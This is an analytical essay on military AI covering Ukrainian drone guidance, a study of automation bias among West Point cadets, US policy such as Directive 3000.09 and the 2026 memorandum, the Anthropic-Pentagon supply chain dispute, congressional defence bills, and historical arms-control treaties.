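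An attacker can also respond to better air defences by sending more weapons. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine shot down 55% of Russian jet-powered drones, and that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on more of them. President Volodymyr Zelensky described the plan, citing internal Russian documents, and his government has an interest in how the threat is perceived. If his account is accurate, Ukraine will need more interceptors whether or not its software improves.

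Close combat is harder still, because a soldier has to tell a fighter from a civilian, or from a fighter who is trying to surrender, and few recordings exist to train software on. Steckler notes that Waymo's latest data set covers more than 500,000 hours of driving on the roads its cars use. Military data sets can be far smaller. Wood and colleagues describe a South Korean anti-tank missile whose makers advertise that it was trained on more than 800,000 images, equivalent to a little over nine hours of film at 24 frames per second. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines from a distance.

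Campaign strategy comes last because wars are rare, no two are alike, and their aims are often in dispute. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) argues that sensors record what an enemy does but not why he fights. During the Vietnam War, the United States scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos and used computers to find supply routes, but the North Vietnamese easily fooled the system. In Afghanistan, years of targeting on an industrial scale did not stop the insurgents from retaking the country. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde use these cases to distinguish efficiency, or getting more output from the same effort, from achieving the aim of a war. A force could completely automate the search for targets and still need somebody to decide whether hitting them would help. But people chose the strategies that failed in both wars, so scarce data and disputed aims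 are problems for human strategists too.

Air defence is only third in this order, yet it was among the first kinds of combat in which armed forces let machines fire automatically, because people could not always react in time. The second premise is therefore wrong as it stands. AI can be worth using in poor conditions if the alternative is worse, such as a person who is too slow or has lost contact with the weapon.

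### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, pilots fly small drones by radio, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Enemy jamming can cut the link, and so can a hill or building if the drone drops behind it. Many drones are lost this way just before they reach the target.

Target recognition software marks objects in the drone's camera image that look like vehicles or other equipment, and the pilot picks one. CSIS reports that the software's typical range in combat has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre, with up to 2 kilometres possible in the best conditions. Terminal guidance software then follows the object the pilot chose and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming breaks the pilot's link to the drone.

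According to CSIS, autonomous navigation of this kind raises the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. If each drone succeeds independently with probability *p*, getting one through takes 1/*p* drones on average, which is five to ten without the software and about 1.3 or 1.4 with it. This is consistent with the report that units now use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. If adding it to a $500 drone raises the success rate from 15 to 75 per cent, the average cost of getting one drone through falls from about $3,300 to about $1,070.

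These widely used figures are good evidence of a large improvement, but not of its exact size. They appear to come from the interviews, some of which were with companies that make such equipment, and CSIS doesn't say how many flights they cover. CSIS describes the gain as three- to fourfold, but its ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8. "Reaching the target" often means landing within a reasonable radius of it rather than hitting a particular point. Steckler was still citing the estimate in August 2026, when it was more than a year old.

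Weight and power are the main physical limits. A small drone has to lift its battery, camera, computer and explosive, so a bigger computer means a shorter flight or a smaller charge. Ukrainian developers train small models on small data sets so they can run on cheap chips. Models that can reason about a scene run far too slowly on these chips. Navigation by camera is unreliable in poor visibility. It works best on aircraft that fly high enough to compare the ground with satellite pictures, and most of these drones don't fly that high.

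Ukrainian and Russian units also get around jamming without AI by connecting some drones to their pilots with a long fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. The cable solves the same problem as terminal guidance and leaves the pilot in control throughout.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By August 2025 the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" but could make mistakes. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped"), published by the news site LB.ua in October 2026, described growing use of AI guidance and explained why jamming may be losing its effect.

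The need for pilots is less certain than it was. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that all unmanned systems still required at least one pilot, and in September *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, found that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. But CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* discusses Bondar's conclusion that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that had autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

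Her report does not establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets, since "autonomous guidance" may only mean that they navigated without satellites. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that every drone in this war needs a pilot. A force that cares little about what it hits can also use autonomous weapons sooner than one that fears killing civilians or its own troops.

Kryzhanivska adds that analysts see Russia's recent daytime attacks with jet-powered drones as a way to train and calibrate autonomous systems. If they are right, the war is producing the data that such systems have lacked. This counts against the third premise, because data for a task may be scarce at the start of a long war but plentiful by the end.

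### How cadets responded to AI advice

How far a force can rely on AI also depends on whether its people can tell good advice from bad. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

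In each of ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could then change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser had been thoroughly tested or was still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right.

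The researchers looked for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In the five easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether it was human or AI. The public changed theirs almost equally often whether or not the adviser was still in testing.

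Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but that adjustment may not capture the full effect of skill on confidence. The public also took the test before ChatGPT came out, and the cadets took it three years later.

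The other main result was that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably don't support Kahn and colleagues' interpretation that people are quicker to dismiss good advice than to accept bad. Only about half the advice was correct, so 44 per cent of all trials is nearly nine tenths of the trials with correct advice. Cadets who could usually identify the aircraft can't have disagreed with correct advice that often. The count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with them and they kept their answer.

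The experiment is therefore modest evidence that a force can train people to use AI advice sensibly. It did not involve serving officers, fatigue or danger. It also did not test whether people fail to act when the software raises no alarm, a failure that matters most for warning systems. Earlier research cited in the paper found more automation bias when software was consistently accurate, so people may check the output of better models less.

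### The example of electricity and computers

The history of electricity and computers is the best reason to doubt the whole argument that AI will not spread to every military task. Scharre, whom Wood and colleagues quote, compares AI to both technologies. Armed forces came to depend on electricity almost everywhere, even though an officer in 1900 could have correctly objected that shellfire cut wires, batteries ran down and a cavalry charge needed no current. Electricity became cheap and reliable enough to put into ordinary equipment, and then new kinds of equipment appeared that could not work without it.

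A technology can also change the tasks themselves, as electric motors did after owners redesigned their factories around them. Similarly, a force may need far fewer infantrymen even if it never builds a robot that can do an infantryman's job. A captured Russian soldier quoted by CSIS said he saw "only drones" and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered.

Kreps argues that AI has gone from research to combat at unprecedented speed. Developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, sent out updates within days while units were fighting. Kreps also finds uneven results. NATO members have different rules about how confident the software must be before anyone acts on its output, so two allied units could receive the same warning and only one fire.

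AI will very likely reach every military function in some form, as electricity and computers have, because every function involves messages, schedules and paperwork. The comparison is weaker evidence that forces will rely on AI for the main work of each function. An enemy can mislead a commander by deceiving an AI system that identifies launchers, but can't mislead him by cutting off his electricity. Computers are a closer match because an enemy can corrupt the information in them. Armed forces still depend on computers nearly everywhere, so the risk of deception alone will not keep AI out.

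### What more capable models could change

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before the current models existed. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do original research. In the British test on a simulated company network, OpenAI's models did new security research to break in. Models like these could do much of the work that makes military AI slow and expensive, such as labeling footage, connecting new software to old radios, building simulated battles for training and shrinking a large model to fit on a drone. They might remove both the technical limits and the cost of integration.

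This objection is serious because so many of the limits are of that kind. An official in charge of an Army AI programme said in 2024 that its data were unlabelled and spread all over the place. A good model could organise and label them. It could not help the Navy in the same way, because ships keep only a tiny fraction of the data their sensors produce and the rest no longer exists to be labelled.

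The remaining limits have different causes, and better models would not affect them all equally:

| Source of the limit | Examples | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Poor recognition, unlabelled data, slow integration | Better models |
| Hardware | Battery life, weight, onboard computing, sensors | Better components or larger drones |
| The enemy | Decoys, false data, new weapons and tactics | Nothing for good, though one side can get ahead |
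| Disputed goals | How many civilian deaths to accept, when to stop fighting | A decision by people with the authority to make it |

Hardware will improve too. Steckler expects that sustained research may remove many technical limits, and Russian and Ukrainian drones already carry small Nvidia processors made to run AI on board. But a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model that runs in a data centre. As long as the computers on small drones have to be light and cheap, the models they run will be less capable than the best ones.

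Enemy interference is a more lasting problem. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms and attack the sites where it stores and processes information. Better AI would help the attacker as well as the defender. But an enemy who changes tactics also surprises human officers, so what matters is whether people or AI adapt faster. People will not always be faster, because software that engineers can update overnight may recover first.

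Parnas's objections still partly hold. A capable model could repair software during a battle in much less time than it takes a programmer to reach a ship by helicopter. It might also prove that a program meets its specification, but such a proof helps little if the enemy uses a weapon that the specification left out.

The earlier theory now looks weakest on judgment. A language model can read a commander's guidance and apply it to a case that nobody foresaw, which used to require an officer. It may eventually do this more consistently than most officers. But people can disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable even when they have all the relevant information, and a more capable model can't settle that disagreement for them. They could let the model decide, but they would be choosing to give up authority, and governments may refuse to do that even when the model is good.

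It is therefore risky to predict that AI will be unable to do certain military tasks, and riskier now than when Lindsay wrote. Another reason for uneven use is that a force may not want to depend on AI for everything, even if it could. Better models do less to weaken this reason.

### Why a force might keep some work free of AI

If every unit uses the same model, one flaw can disable all of them at once. Suppose each of 20 headquarters has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure each day, so that on average one fails per day. If they use different methods and fail independently, the chance that all 20 fail on the same day is 0.05 to the power of 20, which is practically zero. If they all run the same model and a flaw in it causes every failure, all 20 fail together about once every 20 days. An enemy would much prefer the second case, even though the average number of failures is the same.

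Keeping four headquarters on manual methods would almost certainly leave some of them working when the other 16 failed, though it would not make the flaw any rarer. Real systems fall between the two extremes, since units that share a model still see different things. A force could also reduce the risk by using models from several companies, but those models might share weaknesses if the companies trained them on similar data. The danger of a shared error is greatest in nuclear early warning.

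Manual work also preserves skills. The Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns that people who accept a computer's answers without question become less likely to use and maintain their own expertise. An analyst who has not examined raw imagery for years may be unable to tell when the software is wrong, let alone take over from it. Kreps wants units to train for battles in which the enemy jams their systems or feeds them false signals. Such training is of little use unless it includes practice without AI.

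Secrecy is another reason AI may not spread to every military task. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through commercial messaging apps because they were easy to use. In September 2024 the government banned one of them, Telegram, from state-issued devices, warning that Russia could use it to track movements and spread phishing messages. Commercial AI tools that soldiers adopt without permission could expose far more, since people often paste whole documents into them. A unit planning a secret operation may reasonably decide to do some of the work on paper.

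All of this is expensive because the force has to pay for both an automated method and a manual one, and the manual one will often look slow and wasteful until it is needed. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde compare the pursuit of efficiency in war to shops that installed self-service tills to save on staff and then lost money on maintenance and theft. They worry that armed forces will come to depend on automation through a series of small savings, without ever deciding to.

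A force can use AI in every function without relying on it in all of them if it keeps a working alternative, because reliance begins when the force can no longer do the work the old way. The alternative is easiest to keep while the force still has people who know how to do the work without AI.

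## How governments, companies and the public shape military AI

Somebody has to decide to keep and fund that alternative, and the unit that would use it rarely makes that decision. The United States has the fullest public record of such decisions because its courts, Congress and press reveal more than those of most military powers. Since 2018, its officials, companies and legislators have repeatedly tried to speed up military AI, slow it down or attach conditions to it.

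### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that gave the Pentagon 30 days to adopt each new frontier model after its release. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are written into law. The strategy postponed guidance on how to use the new models.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Hegseth's reasoning that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.

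Militaries have a good reason to test and adopt AI models quickly, because companies release new frontier models many times a year. If a model stays near the frontier for six months and testing takes five, soldiers get one month with it before something better appears. Procedures designed for tanks that serve for decades would leave soldiers with models that are always out of date.

But the value of testing depends on what the model is for. Suppose testing delays a model by two months, each month of use brings 1 point of benefit, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests reveal a fault that would otherwise do H points of harm. Testing then loses 2 points of benefit and prevents 0.1 × H points of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when H is above 20. Hegseth's claim may therefore be right for a chatbot that garbles travel forms, where H is probably well below 20, but wrong for a targeting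 model that mistakes a hospital for a barracks, where H is far above 20.

Kane and Chaudhry add that rushed testing can slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and then work around it. They cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so current models may do better, but the wide range is a reason to test each use separately.

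Even without the strategy, American forces would probably have fought the war with Iran using much the same software. Maven's language models and GenAI.mil were already in place when Hegseth issued the strategy, and Trump had ordered faster weapons buying in April 2025. The strategy is more likely to affect how soon later models reach the troops and how much anyone knows about them by then.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

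The US Department of Defense issued its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", though people often assume otherwise. Horowitz, who was in charge of the policy at the Pentagon during the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

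The directive does require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that a person has to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it by hand. A commander could study an area, decide to send in a weapon, and let it pick its own targets there.

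New U.S. autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment must approve it, along with the vice chairman. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need, and some systems, such as cyber weapons, are exempt.

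The directive may also miss some of the most important software. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive sets no specific testing procedures for AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it merges sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike. If the Pentagon agreed, a more automated version of Maven might need the same approvals as a drone that chooses its own targets.

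It is hard to name a weapon that the directive has stopped. Ukraine is not bound by it and needs such weapons urgently, yet still relies on pilots for most of its drones, so technical limits probably explain most of the American delay too. The reviews may have discouraged some officers from proposing weapons, but there would be no public record of that.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year after that. He did so in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security. Trump asked for faster adoption of AI that still respected the chain of command, but did not say what the new directive should permit or forbid. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid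 update could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what would protect them if the Pentagon shortened testing or weakened human judgment.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline. The Washington Examiner commentary *Trump's AI mandate*, published that week, still treated the revision as pending. A law passed for the 2024 financial year requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but the briefing can be private.

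The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, as far as the law allows. An agency can make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it.

Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum calls for reliable AI but neither puts an office in charge of ensuring it nor directs money to the task. That is partly unfair, since Trump told the intelligence chief and the defence secretary, who is to work through the National Security Agency, to produce standard testing methods within 120 days. Getting hurried units to follow those methods is harder than writing them, though. Kane and Chaudhry also say that the memorandum requires agencies to deploy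 new models within a month, but that deadline comes from Hegseth's January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum.

### Fewer people to do the checking

Testing methods need people to apply them. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, separately from the officials who buy them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff sharply in 2025. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

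Another office has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022. In October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the oversight office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Even ten people would be very few for a department of three million, so much of the work has to happen elsewhere.

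If both offices had been fully staffed, the military would probably still have used the same software in combat, because commanders had already been using Maven for years. But Congress might now have an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. Without one, leaders can more easily underestimate the harm its failures cause.

### Google leaves Maven and comes back

Google's departure from Project Maven in 2018 is the best-known case of a company turning down military AI work. After thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, and that December its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil.

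The Pentagon's Maven would probably be much the same today if Google had stayed. Palantir took over the interface, and much of the hard work was tuning the software alongside analysts, which any contractor would have had to do. Losing Google may have delayed the project, though nobody seems to have measured the delay. The protest had a larger effect on Google than on the Pentagon, since for nearly seven years one of the world's strongest AI companies had a public rule against building AI for weapons.

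### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted military work, but with conditions. Claude was already part of Maven, and according to Vincent, the Pentagon also planned to add it to GenAI.mil.

The two sides then disagreed over how the Pentagon could use the model. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's proposed limit on autonomous weapons was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

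That limit probably ruled out little that the Pentagon could have done with Claude in 2026, since models that large can't run on small drones. The argument was mostly about later uses and whether a supplier or the government should decide them. An elected government has a strong claim to decide how its armed forces fight within the law. A company also has good reason to refuse uses for which it thinks its product is unsafe, and contracts often restrict how a buyer can use software.

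On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down, the administration designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security systems. Officials ordered staff to remove Claude from those systems, and contractors could not use it for Pentagon work. The war with Iran began the next day. According to Kane and Chaudhry, CENTCOM used Claude to generate and rank targets from the first day of the war.

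On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to provide frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

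On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined the opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude despite the California ruling.

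On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee Anthropic a win.

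### What a refusal can change

Events since February fit the view that when one company refuses to supply AI to the military, the military just gets it from another. The Pentagon kept using AI throughout the war, and it found seven more companies for its classified networks within about two months.

Suppose each company able to supply a model has a 50 per cent chance of refusing a particular use. With only one such company, the Pentagon has a 50 per cent chance of finding no supplier. With eight that decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.5 to the power of 8, or about 0.4 per cent. Real companies influence one another, and their engineers move between them, so a joint refusal is more likely than that. But almost all of them would still have to refuse to keep a capability from the Pentagon. Even then, the department could run a model that its developer had already released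 for anyone to download.

A company's refusal can also change the terms of military adoption and make it more difficult. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon kept Claude off GenAI.mil, forced the department to replace a model during a war, and led to months of litigation. It also hurt Anthropic, which lost Pentagon business and had its product barred from contractors' work for the department.

So far the new terms mostly favour the government. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people see the June memorandum's rule on ending contracts as a response to Anthropic. The next company that asks for similar limits will face a written policy as well as a negotiator. That could discourage companies from refusing, or lead them to state their conditions before the armed forces come to rely on them.

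If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, Claude would probably have joined GenAI.mil alongside its competitors. The Pentagon would still have taken on other suppliers, because it had signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025 and promised their models to staff that December, but it might have cleared them for classified work more slowly. CENTCOM would have used Claude against Iran either way. The dispute seems to have had little effect on the military's overall use of AI, but it sped up the arrival of rival suppliers and made the government much less willing to accept a company's conditions.

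### Why Claude was hard to remove

The designation and the first strikes came a day apart, so the Pentagon had no realistic chance to replace Claude before the war. Seven months later, it had apparently still not finished removing Claude, since Huamani wrote that the appeals court's decision allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" it. This is lock-in, where dependence on a system makes the system hard to remove or replace.

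Replacing an AI model is harder for a military than for a civilian, who can switch chatbots in a minute. A model on a classified network needs security approval, computers to run it, and connections to secret data. Engineers have usually adjusted their instructions and software to how one model behaves, and a replacement may respond differently to the same request. Staff also have to relearn which answers need checking when the model changes. The Pentagon had to make such a change in a system that officers were using to choose targets.

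Rapid progress in AI can make it harder to justify replacing a supplier. Suppose switching costs $30 million and the new model is worth $1 million a month more than the old one. The switch would take 30 months to pay for itself, and both models will be obsolete long before then. An agency that considered only these figures might keep a supplier it disliked. The White House made a similar allowance when it let agencies keep a banned supplier for up to a year.

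The Pentagon can reduce this dependence by building software that works with several models. An official told Vincent that the Pentagon was working on "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". If switching in the example cost $3 million instead of $30 million, the switch would pay for itself in three months.

But being able to replace Claude with Gemini doesn't help a military do without AI. It probably makes that harder, because a military that is unhappy with a model or a company can change suppliers instead of maintaining its manual methods. The Pentagon's response to the dispute may therefore make it less dependent on any one company but more dependent on AI.

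### Congress and the defence bill

Congress has more power than any company to set conditions on military AI, since it can pass laws and withhold money. Its main tool is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which it almost always passes.

The act for the 2026 fiscal year had nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up adoption. It also banned some foreign products, including DeepSeek's. The ban probably had little effect on how much AI the Pentagon used, because American companies could supply strong models too.

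Another provision requires a team of officials to develop a standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models. The method is due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems in January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that this process can keep up with a technology that changes several times a year. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, the Pentagon could adopt and replace several generations of models before the first assessments are due. Assessments are also required only for systems with at least 500 users a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a specialised model used by a few dozen planners would not, even if its mistakes could do more harm.

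Congress has also sought more information about Directive 3000.09. The defence authorization act for 2025 requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it waives the directive, and to explain why in an unclassified notice. The Pentagon can still waive the directive, but members of Congress can now object before the weapon has been in service for years.

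The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft for 2027, finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way for people to intervene or shut them down, and records of how they selected their targets. The testing office would have to check that the weapons worked against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

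Most of the text came from a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also drew on Senator Mark Kelly's proposals to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Retired Air Force lieutenant general Bill Bender also called for oversight, saying in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that AI for planning missions and targets "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum".

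The draft would allow autonomous weapons, though, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also give more work to a testing office that the Pentagon wants to shrink. Unless Congress restores its funding, the office may have to approve weapons on little evidence or delay them.

The House committee's draft was less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. An earlier outline from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a plan for deploying new models quickly.

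Congress would probably have paid some attention to autonomous weapons even without the Anthropic dispute. It had added a reporting rule every year since the 2024 act, and members of both parties had proposed banning AI from making launch decisions in 2023. But the dispute turned an obscure directive into a political issue, and several senators introduced bills on military AI that June.

Congress also slows the adoption of AI indirectly, by making the forces keep older equipment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would extend the ban on retiring F-22 fighters and limit cuts to the Reaper drone fleet. It would also create a pilot programme on protecting the data in AI systems and require test areas for small drones. The bill had not become law when the House released this text in early December, so its new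 rules on autonomous weapons did not yet bind the Pentagon.

### Voters and the new Congress

The public has few direct ways to influence military AI, because most of the systems are secret and voters have many other issues to weigh. Google's employees had more influence over Project Maven than most voters did, because the company needed them. In a country under attack, public opinion probably pushes towards faster adoption, as few Ukrainians would want their army to wait for better testing.

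A terrible accident might change opinion in a country fighting far from home, but only if people could learn what caused it. An American missile hit the school in Minab, but AI's role in the strike is still only alleged. The records that the Senate committee wants the Pentagon to keep could help investigators determine whether AI played a role in such a strike, though the public might not learn the answer.

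Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The result is weak evidence of what voters think of military AI, but it matters because Democrats wrote most of that year's bills to restrict it. They will be able to hold hearings, demand documents and write the first draft of the next defence bill. Given Reed and Coons's proposals, they will probably press harder for testing and human control than for reducing the use of AI. Trump can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

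On 31 January, a committee of senior Pentagon officials is due to report to Congress on how the department should adopt and control AI much more advanced than today's. Congress required the committee in the 2026 act but gave it no staff or budget of its own. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it had met.

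## Whether states can agree to limit military AI

Any limits Congress sets will bind only American forces. A government that fears its rivals will want them to accept the same limits, usually by treaty. Some such treaties have failed because they restricted useful weapons, but others have lasted for decades, which suggests that competition does not always force states to adopt such weapons.

### Five earlier bans

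| What states agreed to give up | Military value | Clarity of the line | Could others see cheating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping explosives from balloons (1899) | Slight at first, great within 20 years | High | Yes | Lapsed |
| Sinking merchant ships without warning (1930, 1936) | Great | High until merchant ships carried guns | Usually | Collapsed in wartime |
| Chemical weapons (1925, 1993) | Moderate, and low against troops with masks | High | Use, yes; stocks, only with inspectors | Mostly held |
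| Biological weapons (1972) | Doubtful in battle | High for weapons, low for research | Rarely | Held in most states, but not in the Soviet Union |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Modest | Fairly high | Probably, from the injuries | Held |

The 1899 balloon ban lasted only five years because the American delegate, William Crozier, had asked for a time limit. Balloons could not be steered then, so their bombs might hit anyone, but Crozier thought a better aircraft might one day shorten a battle. When diplomats renewed the ban in 1907, France, Germany and Russia did not sign. An Italian pilot bombed Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War.

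A ban on a weapon that states badly want to use can fail even when everyone can see the violations, as the rules on submarines did. They required a captain to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its concealment and had no room for the people it rescued. A German submarine torpedoed the liner Athenia on the day Britain entered the war in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and its submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost.

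Agreements to limit chemical weapons have a mixed record. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use but let states keep stocks. The main powers in Europe held large stocks throughout the Second World War but did not use them on the battlefield, partly because each expected the other side to retaliate in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate in kind. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention added inspections and required members to destroy their stocks. In 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons.

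The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Most other members appear to have complied with the treaty, including the United States, which had given up its biological weapons in 1969.

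This is close to the kind of case that would most damage Dafoe's theory, because for about two decades the United States went without a weapon its rival was building and lost nothing. But the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and nobody knows whether the Soviet programme would have given Moscow a real advantage in war.

The ban on blinding lasers covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but permits others, such as range finders, that might blind someone by accident. American and Chinese developers had already built lasers designed to blind when states agreed to the ban, and China was offering one for sale. No army is known to have used these weapons on a large scale since.

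### Whether states gave up only what they did not want

A sceptic can say that these cases fit the inevitability argument well. Armies had little need to blind enemy soldiers they could shoot, and gas was of limited use against troops with masks. Submarines and bombers won battles, and the rules against them failed. If states sign and keep bans mainly on weapons they don't value, the number of surviving bans is weak evidence of whether they would limit AI that they do value.

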